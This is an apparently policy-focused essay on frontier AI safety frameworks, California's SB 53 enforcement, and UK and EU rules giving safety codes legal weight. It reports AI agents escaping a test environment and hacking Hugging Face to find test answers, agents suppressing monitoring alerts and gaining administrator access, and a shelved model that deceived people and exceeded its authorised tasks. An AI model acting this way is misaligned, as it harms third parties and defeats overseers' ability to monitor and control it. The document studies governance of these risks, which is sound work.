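No frontier developer appears to have worked under a legal duty merely to consider a safety code. The closest evidence comes from developers' own safety frameworks and the first year of California's SB 53. If companies often neglect commitments they chose and announced, a duty to consider someone else's recommendations is unlikely to change their behavior much. But developers have also held models back to their own disadvantage, which needs explaining too.

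### What the frameworks promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers told world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and adhere to them. Twelve companies later published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what each framework commits its company to do. It scores every framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

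Anthropic came top with 34 per cent and Cohere bottom with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best mark any competitor had achieved on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
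| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A company that combined the firmest promises developers had already made would have scored 54 per cent overall, three times the median. This weakens the excuse that the science is too young for firmer promises, although it does not show that the promises work.

The governance scores fit poorly with the earlier theoretical prediction that companies would readily adopt inexpensive recommendations, such as naming a responsible officer. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Perhaps these steps are easy to announce but harder to carry out, since an independent risk officer costs only one salary but may object to a launch.

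Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. These commitments were even weaker than a duty to consider. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

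The researchers adapted their scoring criteria from a proposal led by one of their co-authors, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored only the companies' written frameworks, whereas the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers wider safety practices. The scores therefore don't show how thoroughly a company tests its models or whether it follows its framework.

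### Broken, reinterpreted and rewritten commitments

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, monitors whether developers follow their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's findings on four companies. The group campaigns for stricter rules, and some of the companies dispute its findings.

The clearest example is xAI. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a framework that prohibited it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

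Outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its threshold because the company had committed to a specific number. The later score might mean the company then worked to get under the threshold, which would be a small success for the framework. It might also be due to luck, or to training a model to do well on that particular test.

OpenAI's case depended on the wording of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under that framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim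 it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

That reply depended on OpenAI's judgement that the model lacked such independence, which the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

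Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. That same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that the older model's published evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that the public had been using a new model for seven days without a published evaluation. If Google did run the extra tests before the update, it failed to disclose them, which is less serious than skipping them.

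In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had given in. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

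This closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma between Larkfield and its rival. It also suggests a danger in strict promises when a company enforces them itself, because the people interpreting a test result have a reason to be lenient if that result would trigger an expensive pause.

SB 53 may have affected how Anthropic divided its promises between binding and voluntary documents. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. By Gallagher's account, this framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation had worried that SB 53 would let companies promise little, and Anthropic seems to have kept its more demanding promises out of the legally binding document. A kinder explanation is that the company wanted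 to revise an experimental policy without asking its lawyers each time. Under either explanation, Anthropic probably broke no law by dropping the pause commitment.

### The risk tiers OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI also has two documents. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53, but it still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to severe risks. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

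The allegation concerned the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place it in one of three risk tiers. The safety documents for the three releases did not mention any tiers.

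OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its work on serious risks, and the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. That does not answer the complaint very well, because SB 53 obliges a company to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act, even if it bases its safety work on another document.

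OpenAI has better arguments in the text of its framework than the ones its spokesperson used. The framework commits the company to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Most of the loss of control tiers are also exploratory. OpenAI could also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. However, SB 53 requires a published summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model, so the allegation does not depend entirely on the framework's wording.

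The public may have lost little from the missing tier on cyber offence, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project found no assessment of loss of control in that framework. One example of a tier 2 model in the governance framework is a model that can find and exploit gaps in the systems monitoring it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If OpenAI had published a tier, outsiders would have known how it judged that danger in the models it was selling.

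Similar problems would arise under a duty to consider. If a company can argue for months about whether it followed its own framework, it will have an easier time arguing that it adequately considered a government's code.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the July hack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's court filing, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

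People who argued for frontier AI laws had this sort of event in mind. Yet Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the Act, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thought California should have kept the earlier bill.

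The models were also unreleased. OpenAI's governance framework applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. The July hack might be one of those cases, but the company could dispute that.

OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July. A month later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models still in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. No other major AI lab had asked for changes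 to the law.

The request was a real concession, since the law would then have covered OpenAI's own conduct, but it was narrow. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but might miss agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's data. An amendment would also bind OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed similar breakouts within days. A company that has already had to pay for better containment has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. That motive is to be expected in a prisoner's dilemma and is not a reason to reject the amendment.

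### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and sued on 16 November. His department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

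The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. Neither law is specific to AI, and the caption does not cite SB 53. However, a breach of another statute can support a claim of unlawful business practice, so the caption alone does not rule out an argument based on SB 53. Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued five developers under the Unfair Competition Law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

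Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, removed safeguards that it uses in its public products, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also accuses the company of failing to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

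OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab had found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Other companies may have had the same problem, but the state is entitled to start with one defendant.

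The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Its other demands, which include a court order to stop the alleged practices and the surrender of any profits from them, could matter more.

OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to the filing. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for the difference, such as an incident being trivial or another company asking for confidentiality. But the difference bears directly on how much a disclosure law achieves, because a state investigation found about three times as many incidents as the company had chosen to publish.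 The state thinks there is more to find. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted messages.

Whether a duty to consider a code would have prevented the attack depends on which of Bonta's allegations is right. If managers decided to remove safeguards during tests, the duty could have made them discuss that choice and record a reason. If staff missed the warning signs, there was no decision for the duty to apply to. OpenAI already had policies on monitoring and isolation, and a duty to consider a code that recommended the same things would have added little to them.

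### Carnegie's assessment

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published an assessment of how California should implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, then checks their claims. The paper calls the Act a critical first step that more should follow. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

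Several contributors have since changed jobs, with one writer now at Anthropic, an adviser at OpenAI, and another writer at California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under the Act. Ziosi and colleagues disclose all this, and it does not make their argument wrong, but few people who know this field well are entirely independent of it.

Their standard is fair for a transparency law, and the first year's results against it were mixed. The trust half of the arrangement produced something to check, since the Midas Project could not have pointed to the missing tiers without OpenAI's governance framework. Verification was weaker, with a nonprofit and some journalists doing much of it in public. When the state investigated the July attack, its lawsuit led with older, more general laws.

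### Conduct under the EU code

The EU's code of practice seems to have influenced what OpenAI wrote. The company's governance framework also serves as its public summary under the code, and the framework's four risk categories match the four that the code includes by default. One of them, harmful manipulation, is hard to connect with SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably included it because of the code.

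But influence over which risks were listed did not lead to equal treatment of those risks. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring a model after release may address it better than testing beforehand. That could be a sound technical view, but the Scottish equality reports had a similar gap between headings and results.

The framework treats outside standards similarly. In the introduction, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" an international standard on managing AI, NIST's risk framework, frontier safety laws and industry best practice, but does not list there which recommendations it adopted or rejected. A company with only a duty to consider those documents could write the same sentence, and an outsider could not tell from it whether considering them had changed any decision.

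European regulators may soon test how much such documents constrain developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. An investigation could show whether each company did what it had told the Commission it would. It might also fail because of the same difficulty as SB 53, since some lawyers argue that the EU's research exemption covers models under test.

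### When OpenAI held models back

OpenAI has also shown restraint. On 7 August 2026, it paused work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. It moved the model into isolated testing and committed to outside evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*. Karnofsky had described pressure to declare that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, but in this case OpenAI assumed the worse possibility when its evidence was unclear.

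The pause lasted less than a month, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September with the critical rating attached. The delay was still meaningful, since Larkfield's managers were unwilling to allow a month for outside testing. The critical rating changed how OpenAI prepared the model for release but did not keep it off the market.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in internal alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what its developer intends. The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No regulator is known to have ordered OpenAI to shelve it.

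Law could explain part of it. In the framework that SB 53 makes binding, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels. The Attorney General had also just announced his investigation, and OpenAI might have wanted to avoid giving him another example. But fear of SB 53 is not a convincing explanation on its own. OpenAI decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and the maximum fine is tiny compared with the value of a major release. OpenAI had also released three models that year without publishing the tiers in its framework.

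Reputation is a more plausible explanation. The Hugging Face attack was two months old and still in the news, and another escape by a model that OpenAI already knew to be deceptive would have been very hard to defend. The company also had a commercial motive, since customers who let an agent use their email or code do not want one that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had reason to worry about its own systems too, because the California Attorney General alleges that its experimental agents once gained administrator-level access to critical parts of them.

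In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the company may have expected a positive payoff from acting on what it found. If so, the GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but poor evidence that a legal duty to consider safety codes would. Any soft duty would have more difficulty stopping the release of a model that customers would love and that puts only third parties at risk.

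### What these cases can prove

A single well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 shows that publishing a clear threshold does not guarantee that a developer will follow it, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra disproves the claim that developers never give up a planned launch over safety. Such cases can also show how a rule fails, without any need for statistics. The July attack, for example, showed that SB 53 does not cover some of the incidents that actually happen.

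These cases don't show how often developers keep their commitments. Watchdogs look for breaches, mostly at famous companies, and a breach makes news. When a lawyer persuades a manager to run one more test, nobody outside the company hears of it. Known failures therefore probably exaggerate the share of commitments that companies break. But outsiders also miss many failures, as the 80 incidents in the California case show.

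They also cannot measure what SB 53 changed. Developers were already writing frameworks before the Act. In its first year, their models became far more capable, competitors put much more pressure on them to release, and several developers lost control of agents. These events could explain any difference between 2025 and 2026. Bennear could use factories in other states for comparison, but California's Act covers all the large frontier developers.

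Comparing companies that signed the EU code with those that did not would be an unreliable way to measure the code's effect, because companies chose whether to sign. A cautious developer is more likely both to sign and to test its models carefully, whatever the code recommends. Comparing developers with revenue just above SB 53's $500 million threshold to those just below it would be slightly better, but there may be only one or two companies on either side.

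A more promising approach is to compare commitments within the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document that SB 53 makes binding and another that remains largely voluntary. Researchers could list the specific promises in both, check which ones the company kept with each release, and record when it weakened them. If companies kept the binding promises more often, the law would be a reasonable explanation, unless those promises were simply easier to keep. They probably were easier, if Gallagher's account of Anthropic's two documents is right.

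## Giving a code weight as evidence

OpenAI and its critics argued for much of 2026 about what the company's own documents had committed it to do. A legislature can avoid some disputes like this by letting courts use a public code to judge whether a developer has broken another legal duty.

The other duty is essential, because a developer that only has to consider the code is free to reject it. So suppose Parliament has also required frontier developers to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing serious harm. Larkfield has released its model without the outside testing that the code recommends, and in its one-page record it gave the rival's launch as the reason. A regulator has taken it to court. British statutes contain at least four different rules about how much the missing test should count.

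### Four British rules

The Highway Code advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds behind the car in front. Leaving less is not in itself an offence, but under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a civil or criminal case may rely on a failure to observe the code "as tending to establish or negative" liability. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), decided under an earlier version of this rule, the Court of Appeal held that a breach creates no presumption of negligence. It is one circumstance among others, and a judge may decide that it made no difference.

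If the AI safety code had the same status, the regulator would have to prove that releasing the model without outside testing was unreasonable. It could show the judge the code's recommendation, and Larkfield could call experts to argue that outside testers rarely find anything new. If the evidence were evenly balanced, Larkfield would win.

Data protection codes have slightly more force. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, courts and the regulator must take into account any relevant provision of the regulator's statutory codes, such as those on sharing data and designing online services for children. A judge who overlooked a relevant provision would make a legal error, and the losing side could appeal. In Larkfield's case, the judge would have to consider the missing test but could decide that it mattered little. The regulator would still have to prove the breach.

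Even this modest status may be enough to change products. The children's code, which recommends high privacy settings by default, took full effect in September 2021. That summer, Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests that the code contributed, but American politicians were also pressing these companies about children's safety, and the data protection law behind the code carries fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

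Under sections 105H and 105I of the Communications Act 2003, courts and Ofcom must take account of a code on the security of phone and broadband networks. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that a telecoms company is not following part of the code, it can also require the company to say whether that is true and explain why. A company that refuses can be fined up to £10 million, or £50,000 a day while the refusal continues.

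Under this rule, Larkfield would have to explain to its regulator in writing why it skipped the test. A poor explanation would not be a breach in itself, but the regulator could use it in court. If Larkfield answered "our rival was about to launch", it would come close to admitting that it had no safety reason for skipping the test. The regulator would still have to prove that Larkfield broke its duty, and it would ask for the explanation only after the launch, when the managers had already committed themselves.

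Section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is much tougher because it changes who has to prove what. It applies only in criminal cases, and to codes that the Health and Safety Executive has approved, such as one on controlling legionella bacteria in water systems. If the prosecution proves that the defendant failed to observe a provision of the code relevant to a matter it must establish, the court must treat that matter as proved unless it is satisfied that the defendant complied with the law in some other way.

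Larkfield's prosecutor would only need to show that nobody outside the company had tested the model. Larkfield would then have to satisfy the court that it had tested the model adequately by other means. The rival's launch date would not help, because it explains why Larkfield skipped the test but not how it dealt with the risk. The record of the managers' discussion would not help either. Good results from a separate internal team might be enough, but if the evidence was evenly balanced, Larkfield would lose.

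This is a severe rule for a criminal court, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal considered section 40 of the same Act, a related provision that makes an employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The judges held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer knows the relevant facts. An AI developer also knows more of the relevant facts than a prosecutor does. But the science of testing models is less settled than that of water systems, so a careful developer might struggle to prove that its own tests were adequate.

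### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In 2026 Parliament was considering another code of this kind, under the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The Bill would update the 2018 NIS Regulations, which require organisations in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water to protect the computer systems they rely on.

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 36* (2026), a transcript of a Commons committee debate on 10 February, sets out how the code would work. Clause 36 would allow the Secretary of State to issue a code recommending ways for organisations to meet their security duties. Clause 37 would require consultation and give either House of Parliament 40 days to reject a draft. Clause 39 deals with withdrawing the code.

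Clause 38 determines the code's legal effect. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the Bill, told the committee that failing to follow the code would not in itself be a breach of duty. But the code would be admissible in court, and courts and regulators would have to consider it when assessing compliance. This is close to the data protection rule. Narayan added that an organisation taking a different approach "may need to explain" how it still met the required standard, but he did not mention a specific power, like Ofcom's, to demand an explanation.

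Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, thought this made the code "binding in all but name". As a former consultant psychiatrist, he had worked under the Mental Health Act code. Under *Munjaz*, hospitals may depart from that code only for cogent reasons, and Spencer asked whether clause 38 would override that case law. Narayan replied that the Bill was concerned with whether organisations met their security duties, and that they could meet them in ways the code did not describe. He offered to write to the committee about the case law. An MP later quoted from a ministerial letter dated 19 February, but the passage was about Parliament's scrutiny of national security directions (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)*, 2026).

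A private company probably would not need cogent reasons for departing from a code. In *Munjaz*, the judges were reviewing a public hospital's decision to depart from one, whereas under clause 38 a court would ask whether a company's security measures satisfied the law. A company could pass that test with excellent security even if it had ignored the code out of laziness, and could fail it with poor security however thoughtful its reasons were.

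The case law might still apply to public bodies. An NHS trust that departed from the code could face judicial review as well as action by its regulator. A regulator could also face judicial review if it disregarded the code when deciding whether a company had complied.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, as introduced in November 2025, would also impose a duty to consider on private companies. Larger cloud providers, search engines, online marketplaces and companies that manage other organisations' IT systems would have to "have regard to" relevant guidance from the Information Commission when carrying out a separate, enforceable duty to manage security risks. A company that read the guidance and did nothing could satisfy the duty to consider but still break the law by failing to manage its risks.

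UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. Under it, an organisation that met an officially designated standard would be presumed to have complied with the corresponding duty. The standards would have to include ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard on managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certification scheme. A regulator could rebut the presumption if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the organisation had not met its duty. The amendment would therefore help organisations that comply with a standard, unlike Section 17, which makes departure from a code count against a defendant.

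The Commons passed the Bill on 16 June 2026, and UK Parliament's record shows that the Lords began their committee stage on 1 September. The Bill was still in the Lords in late October, after the government had proposed a new clause on AI. The Commons would have to approve any Lords amendments before the Bill could become law.

### Would the Bill's code reach AI developers?

Before the October amendment, the Bill contained little about AI. Howse (2026) reported for the news service MLex that parliamentarians complained in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill. The code would be for organisations with duties under the NIS Regulations, or under further regulations that ministers could make under Part 3 of the Bill. A company does not acquire those duties merely by training a powerful model.

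A frontier developer might acquire them through another part of its business. It might run a large data centre in Britain. The original Bill set the threshold at 10 megawatts of computing load for a centre that a company used only for itself, and one megawatt otherwise. The developer might also sell cloud computing, as Google does. Selling access to a model over the internet could arguably count as a cloud service too, because the definition covers remote, on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, including software.

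A regulator could also designate a developer as a "critical supplier" to a regulated organisation. The journalist Elle Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the Bill this way. This is possible but not automatic, because the category is for suppliers whose failure could seriously disrupt important services. If an energy company used a chatbot only to draft letters, that would be a poor reason to designate the chatbot's developer.

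Even then, the developer's duties would mainly concern the security of the computer systems behind its service. A code written for those duties could recommend better protection for model weights, but it would have much less to do with whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, or whether outsiders should test for that ability before release.

The October amendment could extend the Bill further. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the Bill could address AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control, including the reporting of near misses. The government tabled the amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary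 legislation and consultation to follow.

Smith describes a much broader power, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that did not comply. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a government can take a wide power for a fairly narrow purpose. They are also compatible with Jonathan Reynolds's opposition to compulsory testing before release, because ministers could have the power to require tests without using it.

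The clause 36 code would not automatically cover new duties on AI developers. If ministers imposed those duties through security regulations under Part 3, the code could recommend how to meet them, and courts and regulators would have to take the recommendations into account. If the duties came from a separate power, Parliament would need to extend the code provisions to them. Either way, the code would carry some legal weight for developers only after ministers had made the regulations and written the recommendations.

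Smith worries that more regulation would delay British access to AI, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. These delays suggest that developers already treat Britain differently from their home market, but they do not measure the Bill's effect because they came before it had become law.

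A separate government amendment in the September list would let ministers order certain organisations, including essential services, to stop using a supplier's products if that was necessary and proportionate for national security. The power would apply wherever the supplier was based. A developer might worry more about losing British energy companies as customers than about a judge considering a code.

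### The EU code as evidence

The EU has already given a safety code legal weight. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, among other duties. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, protect them from cyber attacks, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

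A provider may rely on a code to show that it meets these duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The Act gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards, not to those that follow codes, so AI Frontiers overstated the effect of signing the code. A company that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it complies, but the Commission can still conclude that the company broke the law.

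The code also affects companies that have not signed it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign avoids the code's commitments but has to do more work to show that its own methods are adequate, so it has a reason to sign even if it dislikes parts of the code.

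If Larkfield had signed the code, it could not rely on the code to excuse a step it had skipped. It would have to show that it had evaluated the model properly in some other way, much as a company outside the code would. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds the provider broke the law intentionally or negligently. Larkfield's one-page record could help the Commission make that finding, because it shows that the managers knew about the recommendation and rejected it for commercial reasons. The fine could reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

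### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product, including software, even if it was careful. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for work, or for purely financial losses.

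Suppose Larkfield releases its model in Germany after that date, and the model destroys a man's family photographs while working as an agent on his home computer. Under Article 10, he must prove that the model was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Because Larkfield holds most of the evidence, the Directive gives him some help.

Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order Larkfield under Article 9 to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, with protection for trade secrets. If Larkfield does not disclose it, the court must presume that the model was defective. The court must also presume a defect if he shows that the model did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity still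 makes his case excessively difficult to prove, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Larkfield can rebut all these presumptions.

The safety code has a limited role in this case. Because it is voluntary, skipping a recommended test would not break a mandatory requirement. The man's lawyers could argue that the AI Act's own duties are mandatory safety requirements and use the code to show what those duties involve. But courts would have to decide whether duties about severe, large-scale risks were meant to protect someone's photographs. Larkfield would have more trouble with the disclosure rules. If it had tested the model thoroughly, the results could help it rebut a presumption, but otherwise it would have little evidence to use.

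These rules may do less about the disasters that frontier safety codes are mainly meant to prevent. If criminals used Larkfield's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not claim under the Directive because it is not an individual. An injured patient could, but would still have to connect the attack to a defect in the model. The Directive's presumptions are not part of the law in Great Britain.

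### Do codes harden into rules?

Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP on the committee considering the cyber Bill, asked for an assurance that codes would not "quietly harden into rigid compliance rules". Narayan replied that the government would keep them under review and consult regulators and businesses about changes. That does not fully answer her concern, because even an up-to-date code can leave companies with little practical choice.

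Companies face pressure to follow a code from their lawyers as well as from regulators. A company knows roughly what it will cost to follow a recommendation. If it departs from one, it may later have to persuade a court that its alternative was adequate, so a cautious lawyer will usually advise following the code. The UK Corporate Governance Code may have had a similar effect on listed companies.

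A legislature that gives a code evidential weight presumably wants some of this to happen, but it becomes harmful when the code is wrong. A developer with a better way of detecting dangerous capabilities might run the code's inferior test because that test is easier to defend in court. Running both would cost more and could delay a safer model. The problem would be worse in AI than in an industry that changes more slowly. Spencer quoted a lawyer's evidence that companies often need "a multi-year programme of reform" to adapt to new laws, and several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time.

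A legislature could limit the damage by giving different parts of a safety code different weight. A rule like section 17 would suit measures that experts largely agree on, such as controlling access to model weights. If the code recommends a particular test of a model's ability to deceive people, it might be enough for courts to take that recommendation into account. Parliament should also scrutinise a code more closely if companies will treat it like a rule. A Lords committee had recommended removing ministers' power to use regulations to change the procedure for consulting on and approving the cyber code, and another of Lord Clement-Jones's amendments would have done so.

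### Will companies stop writing things down?

A company whose internal documents can become evidence against it has a reason to write fewer of them. Larkfield's managers would have been better off in several of these cases if they had discussed the rival's launch by phone. The legal department might also want an engineer who thought a model was dangerous to say so in person. The company could then lose the internal warnings that a duty to consider was supposed to encourage.

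Shifting the burden of proof partly solves this problem. Under the Highway Code rule, missing records may help a defendant because the other side has to prove its case. Under a rule like section 17, a company that departed from the code needs records to prove that it did something adequate instead. The Product Liability Directive goes further by allowing a court to presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

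But these rules mainly encourage companies to keep favourable records. Larkfield would save the results of its successful tests and still discourage anyone from emailing about the failures. A statute could require the company to record facts such as every test it ran and every result, and penalise omissions, but it would be much harder to make people write down their doubts.

Incident reports need particular care because a company would have even more reason to keep quiet if every report could become evidence against it. OpenAI told California's Attorney General about far more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly. In the Lords, Viscount Camrose and others proposed consulting on an amnesty for organisations that confidentially reported ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. A similar amnesty for AI near misses could give the government better information,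 but it would need limits so that a company could not escape responsibility for a serious failure by reporting it promptly.

### Can a weak code protect weak practice?

A poor code can leave the public worse off if courts treat compliance as proof of safety. Companies help write many industry standards and may prefer requirements they already meet. ISO/IEC 27001, one of the standards in Lord Clement-Jones's amendment, deals largely with how an organisation manages information security. An organisation can have the right procedures and still have a serious weakness in its systems, so judges could mistake symbolic compliance for safety.

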